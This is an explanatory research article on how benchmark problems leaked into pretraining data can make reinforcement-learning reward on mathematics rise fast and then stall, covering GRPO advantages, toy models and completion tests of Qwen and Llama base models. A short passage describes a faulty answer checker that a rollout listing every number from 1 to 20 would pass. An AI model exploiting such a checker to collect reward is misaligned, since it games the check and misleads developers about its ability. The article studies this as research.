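# Benchmark contamination in pretraining data as a cause of premature reward saturation

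## What is premature reward saturation, and how could leaked problems be involved?

The first and largest stage of training a large language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, much of it from the web. A shorter stage on selected data, called mid-training, often follows, and the result is a base model. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, in which the model attempts each problem several times and a program rewards the attempts that reach the right answer. Premature reward saturation occurs when the reward in this later stage climbs to near its maximum and levels off while the model's ability to solve other problems has hardly grown. One suspected cause is contamination, or leakage, in which the problems or their solutions were already in the pretraining text and the model earns its reward by remembering them.

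### One problem, eight answers

The method's full name is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces it to two model-building projects from 2024, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. A fixed rule compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that this means developers don't have to train a second model to judge the first.

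*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. In one problem, Tom has one red marble, one green, one blue and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must find how many different pairs he can pick. He can pick one pair of yellows or six pairs of unlike colours, so the answer is 7. Solutions in MATH put the final answer inside a box command. The checking program extracts the boxed answer and compares it with the reference, treating equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. It ignores the rest of the solution.

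Suppose the model writes eight solutions, or rollouts. Two end in 7. Four end in 6, because they miss the yellow pair, and two end in 15, the count for six marbles that all look different. The scores are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, turns these scores into a training signal by comparing each answer with its group. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation:

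$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$ and $G$ is the number of answers in the group. In Tom's case the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable, within limits that keep any single step small. The same advantage applies to every word of a solution, so a muddled derivation that happens to end in 7 gets as much credit as a clean one.

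As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages grow when nearly all the answers to a problem are right, or nearly all wrong, because the divisor shrinks. With seven correct answers out of eight, the lone failure has an advantage of −2.65. When all eight are correct, every score equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the problem contributes next to nothing to the update. *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this state of a single problem "reward saturation", though the term more often describes a whole training run.

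### When a run has saturated

Researchers usually plot a run as the average reward at each training step. The curve starts at the base model's average pass rate, the share of its sampled answers that are correct, and rises as the model improves. It then flattens as more groups become unanimous. Some flattening is expected with a finite set of problems.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, give the plateau a date. Write $\bar r_t$ for the mean training reward at step $t$, and $\bar r_{\max}$ for the highest value it takes in a run of $T$ steps. The saturation step is the first step at which the mean reward reaches 99% of that maximum:

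$$t_{\mathrm{sat}} = \min\{\, t \le T - 50 : \bar r_t \ge 0.99\, \bar r_{\max} \,\}$$

The search leaves out the last 50 steps to avoid distortions near the end of training. The threshold is relative to the run's own peak, so a run that peaks at 0.80 saturates when its reward first reaches 0.792, even though a fifth of its answers are still wrong. The saturation step therefore doesn't measure how high the plateau is, and on a noisy curve one lucky batch could make it earlier.

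An early saturation step is not bad in itself, since a model may simply have learned quickly. Judging whether saturation is premature also requires testing the model on problems outside the training set. Rahman and colleagues use two measures from such tests. The pre-saturation gain is the model's test score at the saturation step minus its score before training, and the post-saturation residual is the largest further improvement after that step. Saturation is premature when it comes early and both numbers are small. In their work, the models that saturated fastest generally improved least on outside tests. The cutoffs for "early" and "small" are matters of judgement. Rahman and colleagues flag saturation before step 100 as rapid, but the step count depends on the batch size and learning rate as well as on the model.

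A flat curve also does not prove that a model has nothing left to learn from the problems, because what saturation removes is the contrast between solutions within each group. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B from the Chinese company Alibaba, only on MATH problems that it had already solved eight times out of eight. Ordinary GRPO raised its average over eight benchmarks from 28.2 to 28.9. When they had the model write deliberately wrong solutions and added these to the groups, training on the same problems raised the average to 31.5. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) likewise holds that saturation does not mean the signal is exhausted.

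### Three ways to earn the same point

A rollout on Tom's marbles can score 1 because the model counted the pairs, because the problem was in its pretraining data and it memorized the answer, 7, or because the checker is faulty. For example, a checker that searches the whole output for the reference answer, instead of looking only in the box, would pass a rollout that lists every number from 1 to 20.

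Checkers have faults, though a model could not exploit all of them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* that a popular evaluation program scored MATH's own reference solutions at only about 70%, and they worked with its developers to correct it.

Recall and checker exploitation call for different repairs. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes them by whether the tampering affects the model's knowledge of the answer or the grader's treatment of an answer the model has already settled on. The paper applies this distinction to models that pick up answers during a test, but it works as well for training. A developer can fix a faulty checker, but when the model recalls the answer, the checker has no fault to fix. The answer to Tom's problem is 7 and the box contains 7, so a flawless checker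 would award the same point. The paper compares this to two students whose exams are both correctly marked at 92%, although one reasoned through the questions and the other had prior access to the answer key.

Training can do harm here because GRPO makes whatever text led to the 7 more probable. If that text counts same-colour and different-colour pairs separately, the habit may carry over to other counting problems. If it is a stored answer, the update strengthens a link between one problem and one number, which is no help on other problems. If Tom also had a white marble, for example, the answer would be 11. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that RLVR can push a contaminated model away from reasoning and towards stored answers, in the special case where the rewards are unrelated to sound reasoning.

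Schaeffer and colleagues found that memorizing a benchmark may not help a model solve even slightly altered versions of its problems. They pretrained small models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, with solutions. At around 100 copies, accuracy on the test jumped to its ceiling. When they reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed only the numbers, accuracy fell to nearly zero, the level of models that had never seen the test. These models had at most 344 million parameters and almost no mathematical ability. A larger model can combine recall and reasoning, for instance by remembering that a problem can be solved by splitting it into cases by colour and then doing the count afresh, so the boundary between the two is much less sharp than the 0/1 score.

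### What leaks

How much leaked material helps a model depends on its form. If only the problem statement leaked, the model may be able to complete Tom's problem from the first few words without being able to give the answer. A statement with its answer is enough to earn the reward. A worked solution helps more because a rollout is also a worked solution, so the model can reproduce the whole derivation and the transcript will look like reasoning. Every problem in MATH comes with a worked solution, and Wu and colleagues note that public code repositories store benchmark problems next to their official solutions.

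Close paraphrases of a problem can also count as contamination. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some researchers include even a swap of synonyms or a translation. Angulo and colleagues agree, because keeping the original problem private would have prevented the reworded copy too. Paraphrases matter in practice because filters that look for shared runs of words miss them. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) extends the term further, to fragments of solutions, records of discussions and synthetic data that point towards an answer without containing the original question. A new problem on a familiar template is harder to classify. Angulo and colleagues list it as a separate type of contamination, since no particular problem has leaked.

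A model won't necessarily recall a problem that appeared in its pretraining data. Schaeffer and colleagues found that models whose pretraining text included ten or fewer copies of the test performed close to models that had seen none. Evidence that a problem is in the corpus is therefore not enough to show that the model used it.

### Leaked training problems and leaked test problems

The effect of a leaked problem depends on where it is used after pretraining. If the problem about Tom's marbles is in the reinforcement learning set, the model can earn reward from the first steps by recalling the memorized answer, 7, and enough such problems could change the shape of the training curve. If it is in the test set instead, the training curve doesn't change, but the final score overstates what the model can do.

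Training problems and test problems can both leak into pretraining data, which makes premature saturation harder to diagnose. Researchers use test scores to distinguish it from fast learning. If the test has leaked too, a model that learned nothing transferable may still improve substantially on it, and the early plateau in reward will look like efficient training.

A few data sets recur throughout this literature:

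- MATH: 12,500 competition problems with worked solutions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing.
- MATH-500: 500 of those test problems, a uniform random draw from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), where the other 4,500 became training data.
- AMC: the American Mathematics Competitions, a series of contests for school students; Wu and colleagues use a test set of 83 problems.
- AIME: the much harder invitational exam for top AMC scorers, which its organiser, the MAA, sets as 15 questions in three hours, with whole-number answers from 0 to 999.
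- GSM8K: about 8,500 grade-school word problems, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released.
- DeepScaleR: about 40,000 problems with answers, which Luo, Tan and colleagues compiled for reinforcement learning from AIME, AMC and two other collections.

Most of the published evidence on contamination concerns test problems. Wu and colleagues audited MATH-500, AMC, AIME and other benchmarks as tests, and Schaeffer and colleagues planted a test set. Routine precautions also focus on test problems. Luo and colleagues checked DeepScaleR for overlap with the test sets, which protects the final score but cannot show whether the base model had seen the 40,000 training problems before reinforcement learning began.

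There is good reason to suspect that many of these problems were in the model's pretraining data. DeepScaleR includes AIME problems going back to 1984, and Luo and colleagues took the AIME and AMC answers from official solutions on a mathematics website. MATH draws on the same competitions. *DeepMath-103K* (2025) observes that open training sets tend to recombine problems from such common sources and so overlap heavily. One widely copied source in a pretraining corpus could therefore compromise several of them. But the problems' origins alone don't show that leaks made a reward curve flatten early. Showing that requires a different kind of experiment, which researchers have run far less often.

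## How could a memorised answer make reward rise fast and then stop?

Base models with strong signs of leakage can begin reinforcement learning with about half their answers wrong, in large part because of the prompt. This leaves room for the reward to rise. A model that had memorised every answer in its training set and could produce them on demand would start with a reward near 1.

### Why a stored answer can start with a low score

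In pretraining text, a problem appears as a plain statement, perhaps followed by a solution, as it would on a web page. In reinforcement learning, the same problem usually appears inside a prompt template, a fixed set of markers and instructions that separates the user's message from the model's reply and often asks for a boxed answer. A base model has had little training on this format, so it may produce other text instead of an answer, or put the right answer outside the box. The checker then gives 0.

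Wu and colleagues measured this effect on MATH-500, always taking the model's most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba trained heavily on mathematics, solved 72.2% of the problems from the bare statement and 50.6% with the official chat template. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B fell from 67.6% to 40.0%. Unfamiliarity with the template is the likely cause, because the version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that Alibaba had already tuned on templated conversations hardly changed, going from 83.6% to 82.2%. When Wu and colleagues then trained the base model with reinforcement learning, they found that its apparent gains largely reflected adaptation to the template, and that its score converged on the one it already had without the template.

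The prompt template also affects the score. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. It scored 0.0% with the template DeepSeek had used for its R1 models, 50.6% with Qwen's own template, and 69.0% with no template. They suspect that Alibaba pretrained the model on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a bare question the prompt most like its training data. They also conclude that a mismatched template can destroy a model's ability before reinforcement learning rebuilds it.

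A template can hide skill as easily as memory, so a low start followed by a quick recovery is not evidence of a leak. The template may affect memory more, however. With it, the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered correctly from only the first 60% of the text fell from 53.6% to 20.2%, a steeper proportional drop than on whole problems. Part of that drop may occur because the template marks the user's message as finished, which makes the model less likely to complete the question.

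Further pretraining can also hide the effect of a leaked answer. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of four small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models on 25 billion tokens. In one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test problems from GSM8K and from MBPP, a set of programming exercises. The contaminated models' scores jumped and then fell, leaving almost no advantage over the clean versions by the end. Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions on clean problems, using either GRPO or ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions. The contaminated models regained an advantage of more than 2 points in nearly every case, and 4 points at most. These effects are small, and the error bars leave out the variation between training runs, but they suggest that reinforcement learning can bring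 leaked material back into use without rewarding the model on the leaked problems.

### Understated starting scores

If the template lowers the score before training, it inflates the apparent gain. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu audited seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. They compared the papers' starting scores with Alibaba's published figures and with a standardised re-evaluation by Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. Most of the papers had understated the starting score, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than a properly evaluated untrained one. The auditors suspect several causes, including answer formats, answer parsing, sampling temperature (how much randomness goes into each answer), length limits and the lack of worked examples in the prompt.

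One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards* by Shao and colleagues, reported that training with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 28.8 points, from about 49%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the untrained model at 64.3%, and Wu and colleagues measured it at 72.2% without a template. The gain is about 13.5 points over the first of these baselines and less than 6 over the second.

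These subtractions compare scores from different evaluation settings, which can produce gaps of this size. Across nine reasoning models, Hochlehnert and colleagues saw accuracy vary by up to 15 points with temperature alone. A better evaluation might also have raised the score after training. Settling the matter would require running both models through the same tests, but the audit used published numbers. It recommends that researchers release their trained models and the models' individual answers so that others can check.

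Even a gain that comes entirely from the format looks like real improvement on the reward curve. It can also be fast, because a model that learns to box its answers on one problem can box them on every problem.

### How fast a single problem improves

The template explains a low start. To see why reward might then climb quickly and stall, consider one problem with pass rate $p$ and suppose that the groups are very large. The mean score is then $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. As Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out, the GRPO advantages become

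$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

At a pass rate of 0.01, a correct answer has an advantage of +9.95 and a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.10. At a pass rate of 0.60, the advantages are +0.82 and −1.22.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show what these advantages amount to on average. Idealised GRPO follows the slope of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, whose derivative with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Now let a single adjustable number, the logit $\theta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, control this problem's pass rate and nothing else. A small change in $\theta$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. Following the slope with learning rate $\eta$ therefore moves the logit at the rate

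$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{p(1-p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \eta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

and multiplying by $p(1-p)$ once more gives the speed of the pass rate itself:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$$

The pass rate moves fastest at one half and very slowly near 0 and 1. At 0.60 it rises about 120 times as fast as at 0.01. Integrating gives the time from $p_0$ to $p_1$, in units of $1/\eta$:

$$t = F(p_1) - F(p_0), \qquad F(p) = \frac{2(2p-1)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

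Reaching 0.95 takes about 7.4 units from a start of 0.60, 16.5 from 0.05 and 28 from 0.01.

### Half leaked, half new

For example, half the problems in a training set might have leaked, while the other half are hard and new. The template hides some of the stored answers, so the leaked problems start at a pass rate of 0.60, and the new ones start at 0.01. If $x = F(p_0) + t$, with $t$ in the same units, each half's pass rate is $\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + x/\sqrt{x^2+16}\right)$.

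| Time (units of 1/η) | Leaked problems | New problems | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 7.4 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| 28 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Mean reward rises from 0.31 to 0.49 by time 7.4, and nearly all of the gain comes from the leaked half. By time 15 it has reached only 0.55. A developer who stopped there would see a steep climb followed by a gentle slope and could reasonably think the run was finished, although the model still fails 88% of the time on the new problems.

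Reward on the new problems starts rising quickly soon afterwards, so the leak causes a pause but doesn't permanently limit reward. Davis and Recht note more generally that a flexible enough model does best by giving all its probability to correct answers, whichever of these objectives it follows. The pause also wouldn't count as early saturation under the 99% rule of Rahman and colleagues, because in a run stopped at 15, the mean reward is still rising slowly and first reaches 99% of its maximum at about 14.7.

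The main simplification in this toy model is that each problem has its own logit. Real problems share the model's parameters, so an update on one changes the others. Sharing could shorten the pause, for example if the leaked problems teach the model to use the box or to write out its steps. Kocyigit and Yildirim found some spillover of this kind. After GRPO, their contaminated models also had an advantage, though a smaller one, on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems that they had not leaked. Sharing could also lengthen the pause, if rewarding recall pushes the model towards guessing familiar-looking answers on problems it hasn't seen.

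The length of the pause also depends on how one models the update. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a common alternative that multiplies the probability of each choice by an exponential of its advantage. For a single problem that is either right or wrong, this gives $dp/dt = \eta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so $p$ rises much faster when successes are rare. By the time the leaked problems reach 0.95, the new ones are at 0.28, and the pause almost disappears. Removing the division by the standard deviation lengthens the pause. Liu and colleagues recommend this change because the division gives extra weight to problems that are very easy or very hard. In the toy model the speed becomes $\eta[p(1-p)]^2$, and new problems take 5.7 times as long as leaked ones to reach 0.95, compared with 3.8 times under standard GRPO.

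In these equations, a problem that the model solves 60% of the time by careful calculation follows exactly the same path as one it solves 60% of the time because it half remembers the answer. A mixture of easy and very hard problems is therefore enough to make reward rise fast and then stall, and leakage affects the shape of the curve only by making hard problems easy for this model. Reward can also plateau for unrelated reasons. Many recipes penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, and Mroueh proves that with such a penalty the pass rate settles at a level that depends on its starting value and the strength of the penalty.

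### Groups that teach nothing

Real groups are small, and this makes the stall worse, because many of them are unanimous, all right or all wrong, and so give no signal. Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts Live on an Arc*, write the probability of such a group, for $G$ independent answers, as

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With 16 answers and a pass rate of 0.60, a group is almost never all correct or all wrong. At a pass rate of 0.95, the group is all correct with probability 0.44, and at 0.99 with probability 0.85. The formula is symmetrical, so a new problem with a pass rate of 0.01 also produces a useless group 85% of the time, because all 16 answers are wrong. New problems therefore rarely produce useful groups from the start, and the leaked problems soon stop producing useful groups too.

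*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports the same decline in practice. The share of problems with all answers correct kept rising during training, so fewer and fewer problems in each batch contributed to the update. Okonkwo and colleagues put groups with answers that are all correct or all wrong at about half of an ordinary batch.

They also derive a correction for finite groups. If $m$ is the number of correct answers in a group, the idealised update shrinks by the factor

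$$\omega_G(p) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sqrt{m(G-m)}\right]}{G\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

For groups of 16, this factor is about 0.97 at a pass rate of 0.60 and about 0.37 at 0.01. The leaked problems therefore keep nearly all of their idealised speed, while the new ones start at little more than a third of theirs. When the toy model is integrated numerically with this factor included, the leaked problems take about 8.6 time units to reach a pass rate of 0.95, and the new ones take about 42, up from 28. By time 15, the new problems have risen only from 0.01 to about 0.02. Mean reward is about 0.48 at time 7.4 and 0.50 at time 15, which is much closer to a true plateau than the idealised curve.

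A lack of mixed groups doesn't explain every slow problem. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how often individual problems contributed to an update when the model wrote eight answers to each. Easy problems contributed on an average of 5.26 steps per run, ordinary learnable ones on 3.13 and slow-improving ones on 2.14. This ordering fits the toy model. But none of the 156 slow problems in this analysis went without a signal in all five runs, and 35 of them contributed at least as often as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly. A shortage of useful groups was probably not the obstacle for those 35.

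### Dropping the uniform groups

Developers often discard the uniform groups. *DAPO* does this through what it calls dynamic sampling, in which the system keeps drawing problems and discards every group whose answers are all correct or all wrong, until the batch is full of mixed groups. Adding this step raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of the system's changes.

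Discarding these groups removes no information. Okonkwo and colleagues show that, on average, it makes the update larger without changing its direction. Whether or not the developer filters, the effective training set at any moment consists of the problems with mixed results. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that this set is too narrow because it excludes problems that are still too hard as well as solved ones, which biases training towards medium difficulty. It proposes sampling more answers to the hard problems.

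The filter also doesn't quickly shift the batch toward new problems. At time 7.4 in the idealised toy run, 56% of the groups for leaked problems are still mixed, against 33% for new ones, so leaked problems would fill about 63% of a filtered batch. Even when leaked problems reach a success rate of 0.99, they produce as many mixed groups as new problems stuck at 0.01.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that, on hard problems, dynamic sampling teaches the model to avoid the mistakes it has made without making it much more likely to repeat its rare successes. The paper calculates that dynamic sampling magnifies the average penalty for a wrong answer far more than the average bonus for a right one. This is compatible with Okonkwo and colleagues' result. The average penalty grows because the filter removes the all-wrong groups, where the penalty was zero. Within each remaining group,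 the advantages still add up to zero, so the total push towards right answers equals the total push away from wrong ones. Experiments are needed to tell whether the asymmetry slows learning in practice, but in *DAPO*'s own results any slowdown did not outweigh the benefit of dynamic sampling.

Filtering can also make a stall look shorter on a reward curve. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that the "steps" in reports on dynamic sampling are learning steps, and that the number of sampling steps is normally several times larger, for example five times. At that ratio, a stall that lasted for 100 rounds of sampling would take up only 20 steps on the graph. Finding a group with both right and wrong answers takes many more samples when the pass rate $p$ is close to 0 or 1. By the paper's calculation, a system that samples answers to one problem one at a time until it has at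 least one right and one wrong needs $\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$ answers on average. That is about 3 at a pass rate of 0.60, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.01.

The vertical axis can also be misleading. If the developer plots the average reward of only the retained groups, each of which contains at least one wrong answer, then with 16 answers per group the curve cannot exceed 15/16, or about 0.94, even when the model can solve almost the whole training set. To see saturation, the developer needs to plot the average reward over all sampled groups or the share of groups that the filter discards.

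Some developers do part of the filtering before training. For the reinforcement learning runs that started directly from its base model, *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, removed every problem that the base model had solved in all eight attempts. This and other filters left 13,300 mathematics problems. The eight-attempt filter catches leaked problems that the model already answers reliably, but it is much weaker when the prompt keeps the model from reliably giving a memorised answer. A leaked problem with a pass rate of 0.60 has less than a 2% chance of being solved eight times in a row, so it would almost always stay in the training set.

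## How much of the mathematics was already in the base models?

Alibaba has not released the Qwen models' training text, so outsiders cannot look up which problems it contained. Most of what they know comes from testing what the models can reproduce. Wu and colleagues gave several models the opening words of well-known benchmark problems and found that Alibaba's base models often supplied the rest word for word. But the evidence is indirect for the problems that developers use in reinforcement learning, where a leak could flatten the reward curve.

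### Finishing a problem from its opening words

One MATH-500 problem is to count the integers $n$ greater than 1 for which $2^{24}$ is the $n$th power of a whole number. This holds exactly when $n$ divides 24. Since 24 has eight divisors and 1 doesn't count, the answer is 7.

Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B only the first 40% of a question, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the question exactly, wrote out a solution and boxed 7. The opening words give no hint of the number 24 or of powers, both of which appear in the rest of the question. Given the same words, Llama-3.1-8B, a base model of similar size from Meta, wrote a question about divisors, added five multiple-choice options and answered 16.

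For the full partial-prompt test, they cut every problem at 40%, 60% and 80% of its length. In the main version they gave the model the bare opening, with no chat template, and took its most probable next token at each step. They scored the output in three ways:

- Exact match is the share of problems for which the model reproduces the missing text exactly.
- ROUGE-L gives partial credit for overlap. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.
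- Answer accuracy is the share of problems for which the model's continuation contains the correct answer.

ROUGE-L is usually the harmonic mean of $L$ divided by the length of the model's text and $L$ divided by the length of the original, where $L$ is the number of words in the longest sequence they share. Suppose a problem ends "is a perfect square" and the model writes "is a perfect cube". Then $L$ is 3, both fractions are 3/4, and the score is 75 out of 100. Mathematical questions share so much vocabulary that the score stays well above zero even without recall. When given 60% of each AIME 2025 problem to complete, Llama-3.1-8B scored 33 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 35, although both models are older than the exam. On MATH-500 they scored 41 and 78, respectively.

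Exact match is easier to interpret. Wu and colleagues gave four base models the first 60% of each problem, and the table shows the share of problems each model completed exactly. MinervaMath is a set of university-level science and mathematics questions from 2022. LiveMathBench is a collection of competition problems, and the table uses its May 2025 release.

| Test set | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B |
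|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 43.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 48.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Alibaba built Qwen2.5-Math by continuing to train Qwen2.5 models on a large mathematical corpus. In the two Qwen2.5 columns, the exact completion rate on MATH-500 is more than twice as high for Qwen2.5-Math as for the general-purpose model, but the difference on AMC is much smaller. Much of the MATH material therefore probably entered the model, or became easier to retrieve, during the mathematical training, whereas many AMC problems were probably already in the general-purpose model.

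### From a stored question to a correct answer

Reproducing the missing text of a question earns no reward unless the model also answers correctly. Given 60% of the text of each AIME 2024 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six of the 30 questions but answered only four correctly. It got the same number right with the full problems and with only 40% of the text. It scored much higher on AMC, answering 53.0% of the problems correctly from the full text and 43.4% from the first 40%, so hiding 60% of each problem lowered its score by only 9.6 points.

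Answer accuracy doesn't separate recall from calculation, because a model can remember the question and then solve it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves 72.2% of MATH-500 from the full text. If it solved only the problems whose missing text it completed (54.6%), and did so at the same rate, it would get about 39% right. From the partial text, it got 53.6% right. Stored answers may explain some of the difference, but the best-known problems may also be the easiest, and a near-miss completion can leave the answer unchanged. For example, replacing $2^{24}$ with $2^{30}$ would still give 7.

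Given only the opening words of an AIME 2024 problem about counting triples of nonnegative integers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B supplied both of the problem's conditions, including the constants 300 and 6,000,000. It proposed to count the triples with Python and then wrote the program's supposed output, 601, which is the correct answer, although no program ran. The number could have come from a calculation that doesn't appear in the text, but memory seems much more likely. In another AIME 2024 example, Qwen2.5-7B recalled the question but then wrote a valid derivation of the answer, 540. Wu and colleagues take such structured outputs as a sign that the pretraining text included problems with detailed solutions.

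### Qwen3, OLMo 2 and newer models

Alibaba's next generation of models, Qwen3, shows the same pattern, and recall increases with size. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, the base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters completed 21.8%, 32.0% and 43.6% of MATH-500 problems. None of them completed any AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench problems. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports similar results for the 14-billion-parameter model. With 80% of each problem visible, its accuracy was 58.2% on MATH-500 and zero on AIME 2025, compared with the 62.2% and zero that Wu and colleagues had found.

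*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, a 2026 conference paper, also tests OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Neither it nor Llama-3.1-8B showed signs of memorisation. Their scores stayed low and didn't rise consistently as the prompt revealed more of each problem. Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of recall as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but more weakly. This may be partly because "Qwen3-8B" is Alibaba's name for the post-trained version, which has had instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues found that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, this version completed 5.8% of them, against 32.0% for its base model.

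A third group, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), ran the same test in *Mirage or Method?*. Their exact-match rates on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B match the earlier ones to the decimal. This adds little independent evidence, because always choosing the most probable token should give the same output each time. The group also found no exact completions on two parts of KOR-Bench, a logic benchmark.

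The newest models in these audits date from 2025. AIME 2025 has been public since February of that year, so it is not a safe control for models trained later. Outsiders also can't run the test properly on most commercial models, because developers offer only the post-trained versions.

### Could a model guess the missing words?

Some completions are guesses. With 80% of each problem visible, Llama-3.1-8B exactly completed three of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, which it could not have seen, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five. Many AIME problems end with a stock phrase, such as a request to find $m+n$ for a fraction $m/n$, and a model trained on older exams can guess it. Results at the 80% cut therefore overstate recall. At 60% and 40%, none of the models in the table completed an AIME 2025 problem.

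On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 65.8%, 54.6% and 39.2% of the problems at the three cuts, from the longest opening to the shortest, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 17.8%, 3.8% and 0.6%. The ratio between them grew from about 4 to about 65 as less of the problem was visible. If stock phrases explained these results, the ratio should have shrunk, because no model can guess a long and specific ending.

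Length is another possible confounder. Many MATH problems are short, so the missing part may be only a few words, whereas newer competition problems tend to be longer. Comparing the two AIME exams is fairer because they share a format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six problems from 2024 and none from 2025. If six successes fell at random among the 60 problems, all would land in the 2024 exam about 1.2% of the time. For the ten that Qwen3-14B-Base completed, the figure is about 0.04%.

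With only 30 problems per exam, however, the rates are imprecise. Six out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 37%, and none out of 30 with a rate of up to about 10%. The MATH-500 result is much less sensitive to sampling error. Small samples also matter less when a completion contains arbitrary details. A model that produces the constants 300 and 6,000,000 from an opening that mentions neither has almost certainly seen the problem, even if no other completion shows anything similar.

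A model with more mathematical training may just be better at predicting mathematical text. To check whether the Qwen models were better at completing text in general, *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* ran the same test on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and their advantage mostly disappeared. This control helps only partly, because being better at predicting mathematical text wouldn't show up on questions about general facts. The zeros on new mathematics problems are better evidence against this explanation.

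Skill at solving problems doesn't explain the results either. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the post-trained version, solves more MATH-500 problems than the base model when given them in full. But when given only the first 60% of each problem, it answered 31.8% correctly, against 53.6% for the base model. On AMC, the scores were 7.2% and 43.4%, respectively.

MinervaMath had been public for two years when Qwen2.5 came out, yet the Qwen models completed just one of its 272 problems when given the first 60% of each. So a problem's age is a poor guide to whether a model recalls it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* treats MinervaMath as contaminated, partly because scores on it changed sharply during training with spurious rewards, but the completion results give little support for that label.

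### What a failed completion can miss

A model that fails this test may still have seen the problem. It might have stored a paraphrase, a translation or a solution without the original question. It would then score zero on exact match but could still have an advantage when given the full problem. The test also uses a single output, so it misses text that the model would produce only occasionally.

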